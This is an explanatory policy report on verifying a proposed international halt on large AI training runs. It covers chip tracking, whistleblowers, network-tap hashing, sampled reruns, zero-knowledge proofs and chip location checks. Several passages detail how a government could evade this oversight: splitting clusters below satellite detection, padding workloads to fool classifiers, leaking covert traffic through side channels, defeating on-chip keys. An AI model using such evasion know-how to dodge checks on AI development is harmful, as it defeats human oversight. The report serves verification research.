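Chip purchases could reveal a covert program. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing customs records with declared sites, since a region that imports far more AI chips than those sites need probably has an undeclared site. Banks could also report unusually large purchases.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a very generous upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is.

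Records can reveal a purchase of 10,000 chips even if the buyer spreads them across sites too small to stand out in satellite images. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over hunting for secret data centers partly for this reason. They expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centers act as one. Several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could then carry out a large training run together, and an agency that looked only for very large buildings would miss them.

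Signals intelligence could in principle expose a project of any size, because an intercepted call or a hacked account might reveal what a building is for when overhead images don't. But published studies don't estimate how often this would work. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, don't estimate the smallest site that signals intelligence could find. Outsiders may therefore underestimate what the two governments can detect, but they can't tell by how much.

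### People who talk

Whistleblowers can also expose sites too small for satellites to detect. For international verification, Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, but satellite images as only somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection as a verification mechanism.

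Size still matters, because a small site has fewer people who might talk. Suppose each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 insiders, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent. With 20, it is 18 percent. If the government chose its staff so carefully that the individual chance fell to 0.1 percent, even 200 insiders would give only 18 percent. (The numbers are invented, and fear would probably affect everyone in the project at once, so real insiders wouldn't decide independently.)

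The MIRI draft tries to raise those chances. Its protections cover employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, along with relatives who might face retaliation for a report. It voids any contract that would stop them from speaking and obliges the parties to offer them asylum and arrange safe travel. The asylum offer has some precedent. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists and other specialists.

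Paying whistleblowers might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people who had exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million. Scher and colleagues mention rewards as an option but warn that governments may see them as paying citizens to defect.

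The draft weakens these protections by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing without filtering, even though the body is supposed to disclose an informant's identity only when strictly necessary. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese cluster would have good reason to worry about the sharing requirement. Negotiators would have to explicitly exempt informants' identities from it.

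Secretive employers can also keep their staff from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees don't have to initiate contact. But foreign interviewers would need permission to enter the country and talk to its engineers, and a government could leave the secret staff off the list of people to interview.

### What a missed cluster could train

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit, in about three days. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 10,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^18.

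| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Scher and colleagues on finding it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably relatively easy | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 290 days | 80 years |

(Scher and colleagues get times about two and a half times shorter because they assume a coarser number format and half the peak speed.)

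A cluster of about 80 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft's limit within a year and would fit in a shipping container. No published evidence suggests that intelligence could reliably find a cluster that small.

MIRI expects some chips to escape monitoring. A member of the team behind the draft guesses that the total would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. With 10,000, a banned training run would take three days. With 500,000, it would take less than an hour and a half, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take six days. The chips might be scattered among many owners who never combine them, but a government that wanted to cheat would presumably gather as many as it could.

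A run just above MIRI's deliberately low limit wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous system. A run of 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's, would be more worrying. Finishing one within a year would take about 8,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the size of a cluster that satellites can probably find if nobody is hiding it.

A higher limit would be easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. A cheater would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents to break that limit within a year, and intelligence would have a good chance of finding them. But it would allow runs a thousand times as large as the MIRI draft does, and it would lose its value if training methods kept improving. If training became three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI cites, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 1.2 ×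 10^25 in four years, and 1,000 H100-equivalents could train it in a year.

MIRI hopes to prevent this by restricting research, but chip controls would do little to enforce the restrictions. MIRI cites early research suggesting that about two thirds of recent AI innovations needed less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments, which sixteen H100s can supply.

MIRI also expects the number of hidden chips to shrink as chips fail and their owners struggle to replace them. It knows of no good estimate of how long that would take. Chip failures could weaken a covert program over a halt lasting many years, but they would hardly affect a run that takes three days or a month.

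MIRI's remaining answer is deterrence. The draft allows penalties that range from sanctions to destroying the offender's AI hardware, and a government might not risk them even if the chance of discovery were fairly small. Deterrence works better against slow projects. If a cluster of 10,000 chips needs 290 days for a 10^26 FLOP run, spies and whistleblowers have most of a year to expose it, plus the time it took to build. Nobody can count on catching a three-day run before it ends, so deterrence would have to depend on the chance of discovering the chips before the run or the model after it.

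The draft's timetable reflects the same arithmetic. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. By MIRI's faster calculation, a cluster at each of these sizes would need about that long to complete a banned run. The timetable makes sense for a government looking for other people's clusters, but it does nothing about clusters the government itself is hiding.

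### A promise not to hide

The MIRI draft would forbid each party from interfering with the other's national technical means or using deliberate concealment that impedes them. It borrows this language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the INF Treaty and New START have similar clauses. The rule would bar a country from blinding a satellite or disguising a data center to hide it from one. Satellites might still miss things, but an analyst who found a disguised building could call the disguise a violation without proving what was inside.

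The rule is harder to apply to AI than to missiles. The draft counts cyber and signals collection among national technical means, so a government might complain of interference if its rival removed spyware from a data center. The clause protects only collection that follows generally recognized principles of international law, but the two governments would probably disagree about whether hacking qualifies. Companies also enclose their cooling equipment for ordinary reasons, so negotiators would have to decide which construction counts as concealment.

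Even a clear rule would not give both countries the same assurance. Suppose American intelligence would find a hidden Chinese cluster four times out of five, while Chinese intelligence would find an American one two times out of five. Although both governments had made the same promise, Beijing would be three times as likely as Washington to miss a violation. China opposed relying on national technical means in the test-ban talks, and it could reasonably do so again. Beijing would also need inspectors in America more than Washington would need them in China.

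The gap is probably smaller for large commercial sites. Anyone can buy satellite images that show details less than a meter across, and Beijing can learn a good deal for free from American permits, news reports and company filings. The gap is probably wider for classified sites, about which neither country publishes much.

Sharing intelligence would narrow the gap further, but the draft discourages it. Governments don't have to give the technical body their satellite images or name their sources, and anything they do give it goes to both capitals unfiltered. If the CIA gave the body its evidence of a hidden Chinese cluster, Beijing would also see how the CIA had found the cluster.

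## Can chip use be checked without revealing what the chips compute?

Satellites can't show what a data center's chips are doing, and an inspector with enough access to find out would see other secrets too. Researchers have designed ways to check chip use without revealing those secrets and have tested some of the parts on a small scale, but nobody has yet run a complete system in a working data center.

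### How to check a secret warhead

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. When a country agrees to dismantle a warhead, inspectors want to confirm that the object they are shown is a real warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement would reveal its design.

An information barrier is a machine that takes a measurement, tests it against an agreed standard and shows inspectors only whether it passed. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes one such system, CIVET, which runs jointly developed software on simple, inspectable hardware and displays only "go" or "no-go".

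Inspectors can check whether an object is a real warhead by measuring attributes such as the mass of its plutonium and the ratio of the plutonium's isotopes. A clever fake might match both, so recent work compares the object with a template, a warhead that everyone accepts as genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes an ideal test, which passes every real warhead and, if the host country is honest, reveals only whether the object is genuine.

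Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this for nuclear warheads in *Nature* in 2014, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* followed in 2016. *ZKPs* (2020) explains the method using film. The host prepares two films in sealed boxes, each already exposed with the negative of the template's radiographic image. The inspectors put one film behind the template and the other behind the object under test, and radiation passes through both. If the objects match, each new image cancels the negative and both films come out a flat gray, so the inspectors never see a picture of either object.

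A host with a fake could prepare one film to match it, but the inspectors choose at random which film goes behind which object, so the trick fails half the time. The chance that it works ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. The films protect the host's secrets only if the host is honest, because images that fail to cancel show where the objects differ.

The method works only if the template is genuine, since two identical fakes would match. Checks on AI chips have a similar weakness. Inspectors can rerun a job and confirm that it matches the log, but this doesn't show that the log is complete.

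### Fingerprinting the traffic

The AI methods start with a hash function, a formula that reduces any file to a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. A company that gives inspectors the hash of its log is therefore committed to that version, because if they ask for the log later, only the original will match.

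The company can arrange the log entries in a Merkle tree, a structure with a single hash at the top. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains that the company can later reveal one entry and prove that it was in that position all along, while keeping the others secret.

A company that writes its own log can leave things out, so Cankaya's working draft (MIRI, June 2026) relies on network taps, devices that copy whatever passes through a cable. The taps sit on the links between a group of chips and the outside world, hash everything that goes in or out, and send the inspecting country only the hashes. The host receives the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap isn't sending anything else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026)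 proposes a tap of this kind.

Inspectors can't tell from a hash whether it covers a customer's question, a software update or part of a model. The host may label the hashes to help inspectors choose what to check, but the labels also reveal information, such as how much of the traffic comes from customers.

Chips that run existing models can work in groups of a few hundred, with a separate tap on each group. Training a large model involves much more traffic between chips, so inspectors would have to put the whole cluster behind one tapped boundary or monitor very fast internal links. This difficulty matters less under a halt, when most declared chips would be running existing models.

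### Rerunning a sample

Hashes show that nobody has altered the record since the tap made it. To find out whether the record describes permitted work, someone has to look inside. Cankaya proposes the following procedure:

1. The inspectors choose some of their stored hashes at random.
2. The host brings the matching data into a sealed room inside the data center, along with the details needed to repeat the job.
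3. Three sets of computers, trusted by the host, the inspecting country and a third party respectively, check the data against the hashes and rerun the job.
4. Each set judges whether the job was allowed, for example whether it ran a permitted model or trained a new one.
5. If all three agree, the result leaves the room. For a clean sample, it need be no more than the list of hashes they checked.

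The room might hold only three racks of equipment, but the host would have good reason to worry about it, because the other country's computers would be processing the host's model weights and its customers' data. Cankaya thinks that a leak of even a few bits could matter there, so the room needs much tighter security than the rest of the building. Both sides would also need to be able to trust the taps and computers themselves, which is a separate problem.

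A dishonest computer could also leak information one bit at a time by giving wrong answers on purpose, because people outside would see that the three sets disagreed. The parties would have to agree on how many faults would trigger an investigation.

AI chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat a job, because they round as they go and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. To address this, Cankaya proposes that the host record the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how it divided the work and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has used an experimental program to reproduce the rounding of Qwen3 4B, which has about 4 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models.

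A rerun may fail because the log is false, the software has a bug, or a cosmic ray flipped a bit, and the failure alone doesn't show which. If honest errors caused one check in a thousand to fail, 300 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year. Investigating each alarm could expose more of the host's data, but ignoring them would let a cheater pass off violations as errors.

### What 300 checks can find

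Suppose 1 percent of the logged segments are false. A random check misses them 99 percent of the time, and 300 checks all miss them with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The inspectors therefore have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The total number of segments hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on a billion as on a million. Cankaya gives figures for other cases:

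| Random checks | Chance of finding a fault if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

In a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of a percent of the computing is the work of 100 chips, which could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about 290 days. One round of 300 checks would probably miss such a violation, but at 300 checks a day, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding a false segment within ten days.

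These figures assume that a check always detects a false segment. If each check had only a 50 percent chance of doing so, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance of catching at least one when 1 percent of segments are false. A determined government would focus on making false segments look genuine.

The checks also don't cover chips that were never logged. If a data center had 10,000 monitored chips and another 1,000 hidden in a locked basement, it could pass every check while using the hidden chips to train a banned model. In a forum discussion of Cankaya's draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the scheme fails if a government can build data centers the other side doesn't know about. The reply conceded this but treated it as a separate problem that would require intelligence and site inspections.

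### Catching work that isn't in the log

Chips behind a network tap could also do undeclared work for weeks without sending the results through it, but the host will eventually want them. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much of the outgoing traffic the declared work can't explain. Inspectors pick an output at random, and the host has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. A more accurate prediction leaves less room for a hidden message in the output.

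This only works if the taps cover every way data can get out. Chips could also leak data through radio waves, sound or the power supply. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* would allow a few thousand bits a second of hidden traffic, because stopping all of it would be much harder. At 5,000 bits a second, copying a model with 500 billion one-byte weights out of the data center would take about 25 years. But that rate is also enough for about 600 characters of text a second, so the host might keep a hidden model inside and query it from outside. Cankaya lists as an open problem how much covert use a given leak would permit.

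MIRI estimates that the parts for sealing a facility would cost less than 1 percent as much as the cluster inside it. The estimate is based on three weeks of research and leaves out the cost of guards and inspections. The taps are similar to equipment that companies already use. Deutsche Börse, for example, captures and timestamps traffic on its Frankfurt exchange with 60 such devices, though it doesn't have to guard against deception by a foreign government.

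Inspectors can also check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done. If a cluster reports half the output it should have produced, the operator needs to explain the other half. Electricity use gives only a rough measure of how much work the chips did, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains. Inspectors can rerun the declared work to learn how much energy it takes, but they can't rerun hidden work, and a cheater can choose a number format and data for it that use little power.

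Workload classification looks for patterns that distinguish training a model from running one (inference). The researchers Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector from Anthropic's Claude. According to Cankaya, it used readings such as power, memory and temperature to tell training from inference and to classify the model's size. The host would have to reveal only the readings, not its data or weights, and an information barrier could let inspectors see just the resulting classification.

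A government might fool such a classifier by adding useless work to one kind of job until it resembled the other. Some training also looks like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces many answers and the developer adjusts its weights according to how good they were. Producing the answers can take most of the chips' time. Classification is therefore likely to be least reliable for post-training, for which the MIRI draft sets a lower limit than for new models.

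A physical restriction would be harder to evade. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips is relatively promising. Each group could still run models for customers, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Better methods of distributed training would weaken the restriction.

In a draft, Cankaya doubts that coarse measures such as total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, are enough to catch covert development, and wants evidence that can identify every pass through a model. That would catch more, but it requires a far more detailed record than is needed to check whether the halt is being observed, and the host would have to protect that record from hackers as well as inspectors.

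### Proofs instead of reruns

Zero-knowledge proofs could make the sealed room unnecessary. The host would prove mathematically that a logged output came from a particular registered model, and the inspectors would check the proof without seeing the input or the weights. No foreign computer would handle the data. Most current proof systems, however, reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which companies often treat as a secret.

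The drawback is the amount of computing these proofs require. Cankaya reports that a 2024 system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself takes such a chip less than a second. Proving everything a data center does is therefore infeasible, but proving a sample might be practical.

Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day. With 100 chips set aside for proofs, the host could produce proofs for about 11,000 requests. If every proof succeeded, the inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need 1,000 chips for the same assurance. This assumes that the computation per proof keeps growing with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests, which nobody has checked at frontier size.

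These proofs only cover running a model, but that is often enough to verify a halt. If an operator can show that its chips ran only models registered before the halt, it has also shown that they weren't training a new one. The medium-sized training runs that the MIRI draft permits would also require proofs about training.

Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the results may differ slightly and leave some room for cheating. For computations that consult an outside source, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes theoretical limits on how much faster checking can be than repeating the computation, even when nothing is secret.

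| Method | What inspectors learn | What has to be trustworthy | Cost | Demonstrated so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing the traffic | Roughly how much traffic there is, unless the host disguises it | The hash function and the tapped boundary | Cankaya wants the whole system to cost under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | Commercial taps for other purposes |
| Rerunning samples | Pass or fail | Each side's own computers and the sealed room | A few racks, plus heavy security | Exact rounding reproduced for a model with 4 billion weights |
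| Monitoring traffic for hidden results | How much the declared work can't explain | The enclosure around the chips | Parts under 1% of the cluster (early estimate) | Designs, but no full system |
| Workload classification | Training or inference, perhaps model size | The sensors and the classifier | No established figure | A small demonstration |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Pass or fail, and usually the architecture | The mathematics and the logged hashes | 13 minutes of chip time per pass | A model with 13 billion weights |

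### How soon could inspectors use them?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field, drawing on 18 expert interviews, and describes six layers of verification. The first uses security features built into AI chips. Two more use devices outside the chips, one to tap the network and the other to measure things like power. The last three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work.

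In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify an agreement without the others. With all six in place, a government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat every one, and they have different weaknesses. An engineer's loyalty doesn't affect what a network tap records, and a whistleblower can report cheating without understanding rounding errors.

Only the three human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, and nobody knows how effective they would be against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the other three until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet. Their paper hadn't been through formal peer review.

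The review also considers only large operations, with thousands of AI chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the MIRI draft's limit for a new model. So a banned run could be too small for the review to cover, even if the six layers worked as intended.

Harack and colleagues judge in an Oxford report that rules on data center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. In one route they describe, engineers would install simple monitoring hardware in data centers and build a separate data center, checked by both sides, to analyze the records privately. The five-year estimate is somewhat cautious, since it assumes that training spreads easily across small sites and that methods may improve quickly. It also assumes that governments make the effort, which neither Washington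 nor Beijing has committed to do.

The two reviews share an author, Miles Brundage, so they support each other less than they seem to. Aaron Scher helped write both the MIRI draft and the Oxford report. Brundage and others have separately proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, the highest of which combines surprise visits, hardware checks and monitoring for active deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports their view that this level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", but describes ordinary physical inspections as deployable now.

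Daley suggests that experts from different countries start testing these systems before negotiations begin. Seismologists did this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but their joint group worked for two decades, and he thinks an AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles.

### When harmless answers add up

Daley's worry about combining harmless reports applies even to a system that gives only yes-or-no answers. For example, inspectors might be allowed to ask whether a site has more than 50,000 working chips and, if it does, whether it has more than 75,000, halving the remaining range each time. Ten such questions would narrow any number up to 100,000 to within about 100.

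One response is to limit the answers. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor reads private files inside a protected part of a processor and answers up to a fixed number of questions. Each answer must be "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so it reveals at most two bits. Fifty answers could therefore reveal at most 100 bits, which is far too little to copy a model's weights or code but ten times what the inspectors needed to count the chips. The method also requires both sides to trust the processor's protection.

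Fixing the question in advance works better than limiting the number of questions. If inspectors may ask only whether a randomly chosen segment of the computation followed the rules, they can't steer their questions toward a secret. When the host is complying, every answer is the "yes" they expected, so they learn almost nothing new about its work even from the thousandth answer.

The timing and number of hashes can still reveal information. A sudden drop might show that a cluster had failed, which is the kind of inference Daley has in mind. Cankaya would let the host's equipment pass the hashes on in batches or at random times. The host could also send dummy traffic to disguise quiet periods. Neither measure would hide a month-long breakdown, because the host would eventually have to explain why its chips had done no work.

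Under Cankaya's design, the inspecting country stores only hashes, which also limits what future AI could extract from its old records. But the host has to keep the originals, or be able to reproduce them, so that inspectors can re-examine them with better software. This would help expose tricks that nobody understood at the time, but inspectors could also use new software to probe the host's old secrets. The host could insist on approving every program first, but each refusal would make it look guilty.

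Daley mentions recent experiments on minimal disclosure, in which researchers measured leakage in six narrow verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. He gives no figures, and he doesn't think the results show that a whole monitoring regime could withstand a hostile state. None of these safeguards could stop an intelligence agency from combining the answers with what its own spies and satellites had found.

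### Classified computers

At a military data center, even a description of the computing job may be secret. Cankaya, like Harack and colleagues, designs for the case where the armed forces get no exemption. But both governments would probably refuse a sealed room inside a weapons laboratory, because it would put a rival's computers next to the laboratory's secrets.

Zero-knowledge proofs would suit these sites better, because the secret data would stay on the host's own machines. A military operator might prove only that each job used a model registered before the halt, without revealing what users asked it. The proofs would also have to hide the model's architecture. Cankaya cites researchers who have done this for a simpler kind of network, though their proofs still reveal the model's approximate size.

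Inspectors might also be able to prevent long training runs without seeing what the chips compute. Cankaya describes a memory wipe, in which a device fills all of a computer's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it and allows too little time for the computer to fetch them from elsewhere. Correct answers show that the memory has no room left for anything else. Wiping a group of chips would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the built-in drives.

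A wipe would erase everything at a site, including any partly trained model. The operator could then reload only models whose hashes it had registered when the halt began, and the inspectors would learn only that those models predated the halt. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents performs about 2.4 × 10^23 operations in a week, so weekly wipes would keep any new model well below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. The limit on post-training is lower, and inspectors would have to wipe the site about every two days to enforce it.

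Nobody has tested this arrangement on classified work, and the wiping experiments are at an early stage. The operator would need to reload its working data and could hide a half-trained model in it. Limiting how much it could reload would help, but armed forces with large archives of satellite images might find the limit unworkable. Inspectors would also have to enter the site and connect their equipment, which either government might refuse.

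## Whose monitoring hardware could both sides trust?

If an American company built the taps, sensors and sealed computers for checking chip use, Beijing would suspect that the equipment was being used to spy on Chinese data centers. Washington would be just as suspicious of Chinese equipment. The two governments have already had a similar dispute over an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

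### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia made to satisfy US export rules. Washington stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. By then, American politicians who were worried about smuggling wanted to know where exported chips ended up. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and in its July AI Action Plan, the White House told officials to explore location checks on advanced chips.

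Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

On July 21 China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden means of access that let a manufacturer control a device or collect its data. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the backdoor risks of its H20 chip and submit documents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited the American calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's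 tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to a formal cybersecurity review. When the American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. With Nvidia, Beijing seems to have preferred less formal pressure. According to press reports, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in August 2025 and told large technology firms in September to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November they reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new data centers built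 with state money.

The CAC seems never to have published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and China had commercial reasons to steer buyers away from the chip. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese skepticism about the H20 grew after Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling it could hold back Huawei. Still, Nvidia had no way to prove its denial, because the H20 has tens of billions of transistors, outsiders don't have its full design, and a software update could change what it does.

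### Does the Chip Security Act require tracking?

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. On December 4, 2026, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that congressional leaders had approved it for the final version of the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

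News reports differ on whether the act requires location tracking, partly because its text has changed. The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require mechanisms that "implement location verification". FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved a substitute text 42–0 in March 2026, but Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* still described the bill as mandating location verification.

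A version dated June 28, from the House Rules Committee (2026), is looser. It covers advanced data-center chips sold abroad, and requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted them to a country such as China. The mechanism could be any of these:

- regular audits at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually American, that controls the chips
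- location checks using signals between the chip and a server
- another method that the Commerce Department finds convincing

The June text requires someone to account for the chips, and electronic tracking is one way to do it. Eastland similarly describes the duty as location tracking or inventory monitoring, and reports that the final negotiations changed the bill very little.

There is a similar disagreement about remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill and claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text says only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require one, and it leaves the department's other powers unchanged. It also lets the department demand stronger mechanisms after further study. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster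 plans a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its license before going online. Although the June text doesn't require a kill switch, Chinese officials would have no assurance that one won't be required later.

Nvidia's position has shifted. In March 2026 its trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). On November 30 the company announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software for audits by the US Commerce Department. The software reports which chips a provider has and where they are, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia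 expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Satellite navigation is unsuitable for locating chips because people can fake its signals, which often can't get through the walls of a data center, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The usual proposal is to measure delay instead. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways, a reply that arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sent its message shows that the chip is within about 150 × *t* kilometers.

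Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem nearer without copying its key into another machine. Developers have already demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100.

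This test works well for detecting whether a chip has left Malaysia for China, but poorly for checking whether a chip in China is in its declared building. One millisecond of unexplained delay leaves an uncertainty of 150 kilometers, more than the distance from Beijing to Tianjin. A landmark server inside the building would reduce that uncertainty. But a chip in a secret data center doesn't have to respond, and the lack of a response would show only that the chip was missing.

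Engineers could give chips other functions more useful for a halt, such as counting their own operations and signing the total, refusing to run without a current license, or limiting how fast they exchange data with other chips. All of these work only if the owner cannot extract the chip's secret key or replace its internal software.

A government can open as many chips as it likes in a laboratory, so it could defeat protections that might stop a smuggler. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports location checks but concedes that software versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would probably need significant further research. It argues that software checks would still deter smugglers, who would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips for a large data center. That is less reassuring against a state, because one flaw in the shared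 software could compromise every chip at once. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the tracking features could create new ways to attack the chips.

An attack called TEE.fail, which university researchers described in October 2025, gives some evidence of how hard it is to protect hardware physically. With less than $1,000 worth of equipment, they read a server's memory traffic and extracted secret keys that Intel processors use to prove that they are running protected software. Location checks, which the attack didn't target, need the same kind of protection for their keys, and a national laboratory could spend far more on breaking it.

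Published estimates put strong on-chip mechanisms two to five years away. Even if those estimates are right, only new chips would have the mechanisms, and the roughly 20 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has counted would stay in use. Some of those could receive new software, but not new hardware. Most chips covered by a halt that began next year would therefore lack strong on-chip mechanisms.

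### Keys, updates and aims

China might not trust a device reused in a treaty from an American export-control system, even if it reported only a chip's location, because an American company holds the master keys, writes the updates and answers to the US government.

Whoever holds Nvidia's master keys controls which chips' reports the system accepts, and could vouch for a chip that doesn't exist or stop recognizing a real one. AI Frontiers notes that critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal for an encryption chip with built-in government access. Its users would have had to trust the officials who held the keys, and Beijing would similarly have to trust whoever held Nvidia's.

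Updates are a problem because inspectors can examine only the software installed at the time. Even if Chinese engineers spent a year establishing that a monitoring program only reported a chip's location, Nvidia could replace the program the next day. Refusing all updates would also be risky, because known flaws would go unfixed and attackers could exploit them.

The system also has the wrong aim for a treaty. American export controls exist to keep advanced chips away from China, while a halt would let both countries keep their existing chips and check how they were used. The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States and does not cover Huawei's chips. China would therefore help the United States track American chips abroad while learning nothing about the largest American data centers. If the United States also used the data to decide sanctions, a Chinese company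 that complied fully with the halt could still lose its suppliers because it had reported honestly.

The Dataquest opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* complains that a version of the bill raised the possibility of broader checks through "workload verification methods", which would let Washington see what customers' chips were doing. The June text doesn't list these methods among the accepted mechanisms. But verifying a halt would require this kind of information, and Beijing would be even less likely to let a system built to enforce American trade policy collect it.

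Extending the system to American data centers wouldn't solve the problem, because Beijing would then have to trust reports from Nvidia's chips about American compliance. Beijing wouldn't have to fear a remote shutdown of those chips, since they wouldn't be in China, but Nvidia would still control the signing keys and could sign false reports to help Washington hide a banned training run.

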